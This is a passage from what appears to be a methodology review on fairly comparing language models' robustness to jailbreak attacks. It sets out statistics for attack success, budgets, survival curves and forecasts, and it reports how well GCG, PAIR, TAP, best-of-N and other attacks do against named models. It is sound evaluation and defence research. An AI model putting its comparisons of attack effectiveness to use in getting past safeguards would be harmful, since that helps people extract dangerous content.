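| Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage | ASR with Mistral's best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% | 81% |
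| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% | 1% |

A tester who tuned this attack on Mistral and used the same settings on the other models would report 1% for Llama, although other settings reach 17%. Qwen would seem 37 times as vulnerable as Llama, but the ratio is about three when the attack uses the best settings for each model.

Both measures depend on which configurations the tester includes. The nine configurations of the refining attack allowed one, two or three rounds, and the one-round versions lower the mean. With only the three-round versions, the VSM on Mistral falls from 0.425 to about 0.14. Union Coverage cannot fall as configurations are added, and because each one is another attempt, part of any rise may come from repetition. A tester could check this by running the best configuration alone for the same total number of attempts.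 Two models' values are comparable only if both models were tested with the same configurations.

A real attacker will use whatever works, and Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is meaningful. But they point out that an attacker can also switch configurations from goal to goal. For images, Athalye and colleagues similarly recommended in 2018 that a defence be scored by the most successful attack on each image. An image that fools a classifier with no randomness will fool it every time, but a language model's single failure may have been luck, so the tester should repeat successful attacks before treating them as reliable.

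### Picking the best attack inflates its score

When a tester picks the configuration with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the configuration's true success rate. In a hypothetical example, a tester tries ten configurations, each with a true success rate of 30%, on 50 goals. The standard error of each score is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The expected best score is therefore 30 + 1.54 × 6.5, or about 40%, rather than 30%. In practice, testers usually run all the configurations on the same goals, so the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

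If the tester tries ten configurations on model A and only one on an equally robust model B, A will look up to ten points worse. Trying ten on both doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that on B one configuration has a true success rate of 40% and the other nine have 5%. The 40% configuration will almost always score highest, so B's best score will average about 40%, with hardly any bias. A and B will then look equally robust, although an attacker who commits to the best configuration for each model would succeed 30% of the time on A and 40% on B.

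A tester can remove the bias by choosing the configuration on one set of goals and reporting fresh runs on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. Both sets should contain the same mix of goals. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) does this by splitting each harm category between them. Holding goals back for tuning makes the reported score less precise. If a tester has 100 goals and reserves half, the standard error of a 30% score rises from 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

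The DeepMind study of Gemini carefully split its data into training, validation and test sets, but then reported whichever attack scored highest on the test set, which can introduce this bias. The effect was probably small, because the expected bias with fewer than 20 candidates and 500 test examples is at most about four points, and the study's main finding was that at least one method exceeded 70% in every setting. The same procedure with 50 test examples could add about 13 points.

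### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the target is robust or because the attack is weak. A positive control checks the attack by running it on a target with a known weakness, which a working attack should find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such controls for image classifiers. They kept most of the defended classifier but replaced its final layer with one trained so that every test image had at least one adversarial example within the permitted changes. They then ran the original evaluation's attack on this modified classifier, as well as a random search with about the same number of queries to check that the planted weakness wasn't too easy to find.

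The attacks in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed the test. Later work had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. Failing the test shows that an attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but doesn't by itself show that the defence is weak.

Testers usually can't replace the final layer of a commercial language model, but they can run the attack on an older model known to be vulnerable. This will reveal a broken script or a judge that misses successes. However, an attacker that succeeds on a weak model may be badly suited to a strong one. A closer control is the target itself with one safeguard switched off, if the developer allows it.

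Ordinary results can also contain warning signs. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when random search succeeds where a guided attack fails, or when relaxing the limits on an attack doesn't make it more successful. For a language model, the tester should investigate when repeating the unmodified request works better than an elaborate attack with the same number of attempts.

A comparison that adapts the attack equally hard to each model could proceed as follows:

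1. Before testing, choose several attack families that work in different ways, list the settings to try, and fix a tuning budget that is the same for every target.
2. Divide the goals into a tuning set and a reporting set with the same mix of categories.
3. Run the positive control, and repair any attack that fails it.
4. Tune every family separately on each target, and log every configuration, including the failures. If people do the tuning, vary the order in which they see the models.
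5. Freeze the chosen configurations and run them afresh on the reporting set. Report each family's score as well as the best family's, which should itself be chosen on the tuning set.
6. Run the attack tuned on each model against the other models too. If an attack tuned on B beats A's own attack on A by more than chance would explain, the tuning on A was inadequate.

Including several families of attack matters because one may miss what another finds. On 29 scenarios from the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Even so, the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

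The quality of the attack code also needs checking. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild five attacks, first from the papers alone and then with the original code as a reference. The mean ASR rose from 66.5% to 86.3% with the original code, and one attack's ASR rose by 48.6 points. A tester who has good code for some attacks and only a description of others may mistake a difference in code quality for a difference between attack families.

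### Whether to limit the attacker at all

Many security researchers object to equal budgets because they think a test shouldn't limit the attacker's effort. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with large computational resources, since they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They compare this with cryptography, where breaking a good system would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't offer that kind of security.

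The argument is convincing when a developer claims that a defence can't be broken, because one successful attack refutes the claim, however much effort it took. It is weaker when someone has to choose between two models that can both be broken. The difference between one second and ten is trivial, but a fortyfold difference in expert time, such as the one AISI reported between two models, could put an attack beyond the reach of many people. A test with no limit on effort would record both models as broken, and its results wouldn't show this difference.

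Every test has a limit, such as the 800 queries in the search by Nasr and colleagues. If the tester doesn't set one, the test ends when someone runs out of time or patience, which may happen sooner on one model than on the other. Giving the attack the same generous budget on each model and plotting success against effort shows how the models compare at each level of effort and whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

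An attack can still miss weaknesses after its curve has levelled off. Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke scenarios that the search could not. The accuracy of the image defence that combined several classifiers also seemed to hold at 10%, until repeats and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. If one model's curve levels off well below another's, the tester should try a different attack family on it before concluding that it is more robust.

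## Putting attackers on an equal budget

To give an attacker the same budget on every model, a tester has to choose a unit, and that choice can determine which model looks more robust. A limit of 100 responses per goal favors an attacker that prepares each message carefully over one that sends random variants. A limit of $100 per goal buys more responses from a cheap model than from an expensive one.

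### Six units of budget

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Can a tester observe it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Contact with the target, and the developer's chances to notice | Work away from the target; the length of each call | Yes |
| Attacker-model calls | Effort spent writing and revising attacks | The attacker model's size and skill | Yes, because the tester runs the attacker |
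| Tokens | The length of messages and responses | The size of the model that processes them | Mostly, though hidden reasoning may appear only on the bill |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Computation by every model involved | Limits on access; human work; reuse of old attacks | No, because the target's size is secret |
| Money | What the attacker has to pay | Whether a high cost reflects robustness or prices | Yes, from the bill |
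| Human hours | Skilled work | Differences in skill between people | Yes, but often only as an estimate |

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring an attacker's budget mainly in calls to the target model. Every attack needs responses from the target, but only some use a second model or gradients. Commercial services limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending hostile ones, so real attackers can make only so many calls. Testers can also count calls on any model. The paper counts each separately generated response as one call, including refusals, responses blocked by a filter, and responses the attacker uses only for exploration.

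A count of target calls leaves out any work the attacker does elsewhere. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and sent them to the much larger Qwen3-8B, where the attacks achieved 15% of the goals. A count of target calls would include none of the search on the small model.

Testers also disagree about what counts as one call. The software toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) counts every pass of text through the model, while He and colleagues count finished responses. Some attacks score more than 100 candidate texts on the target before generating one response, so the two counts can differ by a factor of over 100. For attacks that run over a conversation, the benchmark *MT-JailBench* (2026) counts turns, retries and restarts toward the budget because each gives the attacker another chance to recover from a refusal.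 It limited several attacks to three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts, and these limits weakened some attacks much more than others.

An attacker can make fewer calls to the target model by doing more work before each one. Against Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues compared PAIR, which revises its message after reading each reply, with ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and checks it before sending anything. To achieve 60 of 100 goals, PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and made an average of 7.1 calls to its attacker model. ReNeLLM needed a budget of only one target call but averaged 17.5 attacker calls. These counts understate ReNeLLM's effort because they leave out the filter it uses for its checks. The value of an attacker call also depends on the attacker model. When the researchers replaced one attacker model of about seven billion parameters with another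 of similar size, the average attack success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

Counting tokens distinguishes a one-line message from a 50-page one, but a token budget that includes the target's output can favour models that write long responses. He and colleagues allowed ordinary models 1,024 tokens per response and models that reason before answering 3,072. If they had fixed the total number of tokens instead, the attacker could have obtained only a third as many full-length responses from a reasoning model, and that alone would have made the model look more robust. It is better to limit the attacker's tokens and report the target's separately.

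Budgets measured in money have a similar problem because they depend on prices. Suppose two models each take 40 calls to break, but calls to one cost five times as much. That model then costs five times as much to break, and a price cut would make it look weaker even if the model itself had not changed. Dollar costs, such as Timm and colleagues' figures for universal jailbreaks, are most useful when reported with the prices and the number of calls.

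The hours people spend attacking a model are hard to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks in a model with added safeguards. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs and participants' reports at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Two models tested this way could receive very different amounts of effort without the tester noticing.

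### Eleven attacks with up to 100 target calls

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench as goals. Each attack could call the target model up to 100 times per goal and stopped at its first success. Three attacks use a fixed list of five or eight templates, so they ended when they ran out of templates. For the others, the researchers recorded the share of goals achieved within each number of calls from 1 to 100. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged the responses.

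On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of two attacks changed with the budget. TAP, a tree search that extends its most promising attack texts and drops the rest, achieved 60.5% of the goals within five calls, compared with 43.5% for a best-of-N attack. Within 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The gap at five calls is hard to attribute to luck because it is 34 goals out of 200, but the gap of nine goals at 100 calls is weaker evidence. However, the ranking also reversed in the average over all five models on a separate set of 100 goals. TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the attacks tied at 30, and best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

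The results for small budgets may be unfair to some attacks because they come from runs in which the attacker had 100 calls. An attacker that knows it has only five calls would plan differently, for instance by skipping exploration. If a small budget matters to the comparison, the tester should tune and run the attack separately for that budget.

The ranking of the targets changed with the attack, even though every attack had the same budget, which matters more for someone comparing models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) within 100 calls for three of the five models. gpt-oss-120b is the larger of OpenAI's two open models.

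| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o looks more robust than gpt-oss-120b by 16.5 points under best-of-N but less robust by 48 points under PAIR. The same reversal appeared on the other set of goals and with a different attacker model behind PAIR, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reason may be that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that an attacker learns little from a refusal. He et al. suggest this about a different attack, but PAIR and TAP also use the target's replies for guidance. Best-of-N doesn't, so uniform refusals wouldn't hinder it.

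Newer models showed the same instability in a smaller test with 100 goals, up to 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge. TAP achieved 50% of the goals against GPT-5, 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. ReNeLLM achieved 31%, 21% and 54% against the same models. The two attacks had almost the same average over the three models, 35.0% and 35.3%, but Gemini was the most robust under TAP and the least robust under ReNeLLM. An equal budget therefore removes one source of unfairness, but testers still need several kinds of attack.

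The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the goals, so they don't include the variation from running an attack again. The paper's two sets of best-of-N results on the HarmBench goals, which have apparently identical settings, give some indication of that variation. They differ by 0.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the model, which is far too little to explain the reversal between PAIR and best-of-N. On Llama 3.1 8B, where best-of-N beat TAP by 4.5 points at 100 calls, the two sets differ by only half a point.

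### Counting the attacker's computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues object that a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as equally expensive. They propose counting FLOPs, the elementary arithmetic operations that the models perform. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient takes roughly twice as many again. The researchers applied this rule to three attacks:

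- The template attack picks a ready-made template at random for each step. A step costs 2 × N(target) × L(response) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge input).
- PAIR costs the same plus 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker), because another model writes each new message.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the text search from the Llama 2 comparison above, costs the same as the template attack plus 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(attack text). The 131 consists of 128 candidate texts that GCG scores on the target and an allowance of three for the gradient.

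For a target with seven billion parameters, an attack text of 100 tokens and a response of 250 tokens, one step of the template attack requires 3.5 trillion operations (3.5 TFLOPs) on the target alone, while one step of GCG requires about 187 trillion. With a budget of ten steps each, GCG would use over 50 times as much computation on the target as the template attack.

The researchers plotted a "risk-compute curve", which shows the share of goals achieved against the average computation spent per goal. They also reported how much computation an attack needed to achieve half of the goals. Each attack had up to ten steps per goal, and the researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

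Comparing Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training is especially useful because the two models are the same size. A difference in computation therefore can't come from one model needing more of it to run.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, safety-trained version | TFLOPs to 50%, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50%, safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |
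| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Template attack | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra training made the model more robust to PAIR and much less robust to GCG. The 95% intervals across the ten seeds extend at most two points either side of these success rates, so random variation between seeds does not explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared on a second set of goals, although the two sets overlap. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which contained attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write.

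How much each row matters depends on the attacker's access. GCG needs the model's internals, which anyone can download in this case. A company that offers the safety-trained model only through its own interface might care more about PAIR and the template attack. For an attacker who can choose the best of all three, safety training lowers the success rate from 98% to 83%, so it helped overall despite the new weakness.

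The "not reached" for GCG means only that ten steps were not enough. GCG had 500 steps in the Llama 2 comparison, so ten is a light test, and the original model might also have passed 50% with a longer search.

Counting FLOPs can also understate the effort that went into developing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as a zero-FLOPs attack. The count excludes the work of finding those jailbreaks.

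### Do larger models cost more to break?

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a GCG attacker needs much more computation against larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the computation needed to achieve half of the goals rose from 20.0 TFLOPs for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 399.7 TFLOPs for the seven-billion-parameter model, a 20-fold increase for a model 15 times the size.

Most of that increase may come only from the extra compute needed to run a larger target. GCG uses most of its compute passing text through the target, and each pass takes about 15 times as much compute on the larger model. Dividing the 20-fold increase by 15 leaves only about a third more searching. The larger model was still more robust when attacks were limited by steps instead of compute. GCG's success rate within ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one.

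Under the template attack, computation rose by a factor of only 2.8, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, and the success rate fell from 99% to 94%. The researchers conclude that size gives little protection against low-compute attacks. The success rates support this, but the factor of 2.8 is hard to interpret because it combines the target's computation, which grows with its size, and the judge's, which stays the same.

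The published totals also seem inconsistent with the formulas. At the paper's average judge input of about 2,000 tokens, one call to its eight-billion-parameter judge should take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model. If the totals include a fixed amount of compute for the judge, GCG's searching increased by more than a third, because that amount makes up a larger share of the small model's total.

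Whether the budget should include the computation used to run the target depends on who pays for it. Someone attacking a downloaded model has to run it, so a larger model costs the attacker more. On a commercial service, the developer runs the model, and the customer pays a price that may not closely match the computation used. In either case, a tester comparing models of different sizes should report the number of steps or target calls alongside the FLOPs. Otherwise, a model that is ten times larger but breaks at the same step will look ten times as robust.

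### First success as survival data

If an attack run ends without a success, the tester knows only that success would have taken more than the budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call such observations censored, and their methods for analyzing them also work for attacks.

Averaging only the successful runs can give a misleading result, because it leaves out the goals that would have taken the most calls. In He and colleagues' experiment, best-of-N used an average of 60.9 calls per goal on gpt-oss-120b and 64.2 on GPT-4o, counting each unbroken goal as 100 calls. Given the success rates, the successful runs alone averaged about 45 calls on gpt-oss-120b and 34 on GPT-4o. By that average, GPT-4o seems easier to break, even though the attack failed on more of its goals.

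The averages of 60.9 and 64.2 avoid this mistake. Statisticians call this quantity a restricted mean. If T is the number of the first successful call and B is the budget, then

E[min(T, B)] = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed over b = 0 to B − 1

where ASR@0 is zero. On a graph of success against budget, this is the area above the curve. A higher value means that the model held out longer on average, up to the budget. The value can never exceed B, so two restricted means are comparable only if the budgets are equal. The summary in *Helpful to a Fault* uses the area below the curve instead, which carries nearly the same information.

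In that study, the ranking of five AI agents stayed the same as the budget increased to ten attack strategies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest to break and Qwen3-Next the easiest. However, one strategy could take up to ten turns of conversation, so an equal number of strategies doesn't guarantee an equal number of calls to the target.

If every unsuccessful run uses the full budget, the share of goals broken by each call already gives the correct curve. If some runs stop early, for example because a server fails, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It calculates the share of goals still unbroken after b calls as

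S(b) = Π (1 − d(k)/n(k)), multiplied over k = 1 to b

where n(k) is the number of runs still in progress just before call k, and d(k) is the number that first succeed on that call. In an invented example, an attacker starts ten runs and four succeed. A server failure then ends two of the other six. Two of the remaining four succeed before the budget runs out. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives an ASR of 60%, and dropping them gives 75%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (6/10 × 2/4), or 70%.

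This method assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone on like the others. That is reasonable if a server failed, but wrong if the developer suspended the attacker's account for suspicious behaviour. A suspension means the safeguard worked, so treating the run as interrupted would make the target look weaker than it is. If account suspension is among the safeguards under test, the tester should count the run as a failed attack.

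Survival analysis also offers the hazard ratio, which compares two groups of attacks by the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. *Helpful to a Fault* uses it to compare attack languages. On Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for attacks in Telugu relative to English was 0.44 to 0.74, so each further strategy was less likely to succeed in Telugu. A tester could compare two models in the same way, but the standard method assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout the attack. This assumption fails for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version under PAIR, so a single ratio would hide that the original model was more robust at the lowest levels of computation and the safety-trained one was more robust later.

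### Cost per success and discounted scores

Cost per success is the average spending per goal divided by the attack success rate (ASR). It suits an attacker who works through a long list of goals, gives up on each when its budget runs out, and doesn't care which succeed. Based on He and colleagues' figures, best-of-N needs about 86 target calls per success on gpt-oss-120b and 118 on GPT-4o, while PAIR needs about 258 and 37.

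The result depends heavily on when the attacker gives up. In the invented example from the discussion of success probabilities, ten of model A's 100 goals always break and the other 90 never do, while each attempt on model B has a 2% chance of success. With a budget of one attempt per goal, a success takes an average of ten attempts on A and 50 on B. With a budget of 50 attempts per goal, the average is still 50 on B, but it rises to 451 on A because the attacker makes 50 attempts at each goal that never breaks. Model A therefore goes from needing a fifth as many attempts per success as B to needing about nine times as many.

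The ratio is also unstable when successes are rare. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for multi-turn conversations and divided the cost per success with the defence by the cost per success without it. Against seven attacks, the cost rose by factors between 3.1 and 122. The factor of 122 comes from an attack whose success rate on 120 goals fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or two successes. With the same spending, one success would have given a factor of about 244, and three about 81. The average spending per goal rose only about 2.3-fold, and the rest of the factor comes from dividing by a very small success rate.

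Miah and colleagues measured effort in turns for some attacks and in whole attempts, iterations or reformulations for others. Readers can therefore use their factors to compare two defences under the same attack, but an average over the seven attacks would have no clear meaning.

Discounted success rates avoid dividing by a small number, but they depend on an arbitrary penalty. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives each success a credit of

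1 − c(K/N)²

where K is the number of extra steps the attack took, N is the maximum and c sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose c = 0.2, so even the slowest success earns 80% of the full credit. The discount can therefore never reverse the order of two models if the lower ASR is less than 80% of the higher one.

In the paper's results for PAIR, the discount had no effect on the comparison between models. The ASRs on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, exactly 80% of the originals. The researchers let PAIR use all 20 iterations on every goal, so every success received the maximum penalty. For GCG, they counted steps only up to the attack text with the best optimization score, so the discount ignores the steps the search ran after that point, up to the end of its budget.

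### What to record and report

The most useful way to report the results is to plot both models' attack success rates (ASR) on the same axes, at every budget up to a common maximum. For a closed model, the best unit of budget is calls to the target, because the tester can count them and a real attacker can make only a limited number. For an open model that the attacker can download, computation may matter more, but the report should still include the curve over target calls or steps so that readers can compare models of different sizes.

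Along with the curve, the tester should report the use of a second resource that could explain the gap. For an attack that uses a language model to write its messages, this could be the average number of attacker-model calls at each target-call budget. Suppose the attack makes the same number of target calls on models A and B but succeeds less often on A. If it made more attacker-model calls on A, lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. If it made far fewer, the tester should find out why before concluding that A is more robust. For human attackers, the second resource could be hours spent, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

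The tester should choose the maximum budget before the test, along with one or two smaller budgets that match realistic attackers, such as a single call for an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page. If the curves cross, the tester should report where. A restricted mean can summarize each curve but can't replace it, since two curves that cross may have the same restricted mean.

Logging every attempt makes these calculations possible later. The log should contain the goal, the number of the target call, the tokens sent and received, the calls to the attacker model and the judge, and the reason the run ended. Judge calls are easy to forget because most tests stop automatically at the first success, but a real best-of-N attacker may have to read up to 100 responses to find the one that worked.

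Finally, the tester should log the resources used to find an attack separately from those used to run it, as *AdversariaLLM* does. GCG uses most of its resources on the search, while best-of-N uses nearly all of them on repeated responses. If an attack works on many goals, the attacker has to search for it only once. Anything else the attacker learns and reuses during a campaign also has to be found only once, so the tester should report the total budget of the campaign as well as the budget per goal.

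## How success grows with repeated attempts

Plotting attack success against budget requires many attempts on every goal, and testing large budgets takes a lot of work. If the attempts are independent, a tester can avoid some of this work by calculating the success rate for every budget up to the number of attempts stored. With further assumptions, the tester can also forecast the success rate for larger budgets. These forecasts are often close, but they can still rank two models in the wrong order.

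### Why the average success probability isn't enough

If attempts at a goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over the goals gives the earlier formula for ASR@N:

ASR@N = (1/G) Σ [1 − (1 − p(g))^N], summed over all G goals

Averaging p across goals before applying the formula usually gives the wrong answer. In an invented example, every goal has a success probability of 1% against model A, while against model B a fifth of the goals have a probability of 10% and the rest have a probability of zero.

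| Attempts per goal | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| 19 | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 20.0% |

Model B looks worse after one attempt, but the curves cross near 19 attempts, and by 100 the attacker achieves three times as many goals against A as against B. A tester who knew only B's average success rate of 2% per attempt and put it into the formula would get 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, instead of the actual 20%.

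The shortcut overestimates success unless every goal is equally hard or N is 1, in which case it is exact. Because (1 − p)^N curves upward when plotted against p, goals that are harder than average add more failures than easier goals remove. Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying the shortcut to requests of different difficulty.

Real safeguards can differ in the same way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Gemma-2-9B with 100 goals and 100 attempts per goal. A self-check, in which the model assesses each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker achieved 12 goals against the self-check and 10 against the filter. If all goals had been equally hard, the same per-attempt rates would have produced about 18 successes against the self-check and 99 against the filter.

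### Estimating the curve from stored attempts

A tester never sees p itself, only that n attempts at a goal produced c successes. The obvious method is to use c/n in place of p, which gives the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^N. A better estimate is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of N stored attempts that contain no success. If fewer than N attempts failed, every set contains a success and the estimate is 1. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 for scoring AI-written code.

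Suppose one of ten stored attempts succeeded and the tester wants to estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, 126 leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 0.50. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

The estimator based on counting sets is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible outcomes equals the true value. This is because any set of N independent attempts is a fair sample of what an attacker with N attempts would experience. The plug-in formula is biased. For a goal with a true success probability of 10%, the true value is 0.41, and the plug-in formula gives this answer when ten attempts produce exactly one success. But that happens only 39% of the time. Ten attempts produce no successes 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Averaged over all these outcomes, the plug-in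 formula gives 0.35, while the estimator based on counting sets gives 0.41.

The estimate for a single goal is still noisy, so it is most useful when averaged over many goals. It also requires at least N stored attempts per goal, so a tester with 100 attempts per goal can draw the curve from 1 to 100 but needs a forecast for anything beyond that.

### Attempts that don't fit the formula

The estimator assumes that the order of attempts doesn't matter, which is wrong for the steps inside an adaptive run. Suppose an attacker spends the first seven steps of a ten-step run learning about the target, then succeeds on steps eight, nine and ten. With n = 10 and c = 3, the estimator gives a 92% chance of success within five steps, although an attacker who stopped after five steps of this run would not have succeeded.

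The same calculation also works for whole restarts. If three of ten fresh runs succeed, the chance that at least one of five fresh runs succeeds is about 92%. Each run counts as one attempt, however many times it calls the target, and no run may use information from an earlier one. To measure success within a run, the tester can use the survival curve described earlier.

Stopping at the first success also biases the estimated success rate upward, even when the attempts are independent. If the first success comes on attempt T, the estimate is one success in T attempts, or 1/T. For a goal with a true success probability of 10%, this estimate averages about 26%. A tester can avoid the bias by making a fixed number of attempts, regardless of when the first success comes. If that is impractical, the survival curve gives a rougher estimate without the bias.

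Duplicate responses cause a problem that is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues found it in their own experiment, where one attack sent the same text 100 times to a target at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of small numerical variations in the computation, so the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt. They then raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran everything.

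They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts, then checking the median across goals. In their corrected main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value doesn't always mean something is wrong, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message also produces identical responses.

The stored attempts must also be the kind the attacker would make. Ten responses to each of ten attack texts are not equivalent to one response to each of 100 texts, because some texts work better than others. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent attack texts that had succeeded once again and got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) shows that, for the same total number of responses, drawing a new text each time is, on average, at least as likely to succeed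 as repeating one text. This is again because (1 − p)^N curves upward as a function of p, which here varies across texts instead of goals.

### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues ran a best-of-N attack on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. They found that the success curves of many models closely followed

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly success grows. This is a power law. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b log N, which is a straight line that a tester can fit by ordinary regression. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of goals still unbroken. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts then cut that share in half.

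The attack achieved 41% of the goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A power law through these two points has b ≈ 0.28. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 50% to 89% over the same range, which gives b ≈ 0.39. If Claude's curve continued this way, the attacker would need about three million attempts per goal to reach 95%, but no measurement comes near that many attempts.

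To test the power law as a forecast, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text attacks and 4.6 points across text, image and audio attacks. The image and audio attacks went up to 7,200 attempts. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

One cause may be how the curves were constructed. Each run stopped at its first success, and its record was then shuffled to simulate more runs. Shuffling can only move the success to an earlier attempt, which raises the curve at small budgets and makes the fitted line too flat.

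A power law is surprising here because the chance of failure on each individual goal shrinks exponentially. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for individual goals in the data from Hughes and colleagues, then showed how the average over goals can still follow a power law.

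For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). Suppose that near p = 0 the density of goals, which gives the relative number at each value of p, is C·p^(b − 1), with C a constant. The share of goals unbroken after many attempts is then

∫ e^(−pN) · C·p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. After N attempts, most of the remaining goals have a success probability below about 1/N, and the share of goals that hard falls in proportion to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in the average requires this pattern among the hardest goals.

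This explanation also accounts for why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original study, with an ASR that rose faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, so there was no such group of very hard goals. The exponent b therefore describes a model together with a list of goals, and adding very hard goals to the list can change b even if the model stays the same.

### Forecasts from a beta distribution

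Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) makes the total equal 1. The average success probability is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more goals near zero.

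To find the share of goals unbroken after N attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate. The multiplication only changes β to β + N, so the result is

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The approximation holds for large N. It is again a power law, with α as the exponent.

A tester fits α and β by finding the values that make the observed success counts most likely, which accounts for the noise in each goal's count. In simulations with 159 goals, 50 attempts per goal gave almost as good a fit as 1,000. With a total of 10,000 attempts, the best estimate of α came from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals, so adding goals often improves the estimate more than adding attempts per goal.

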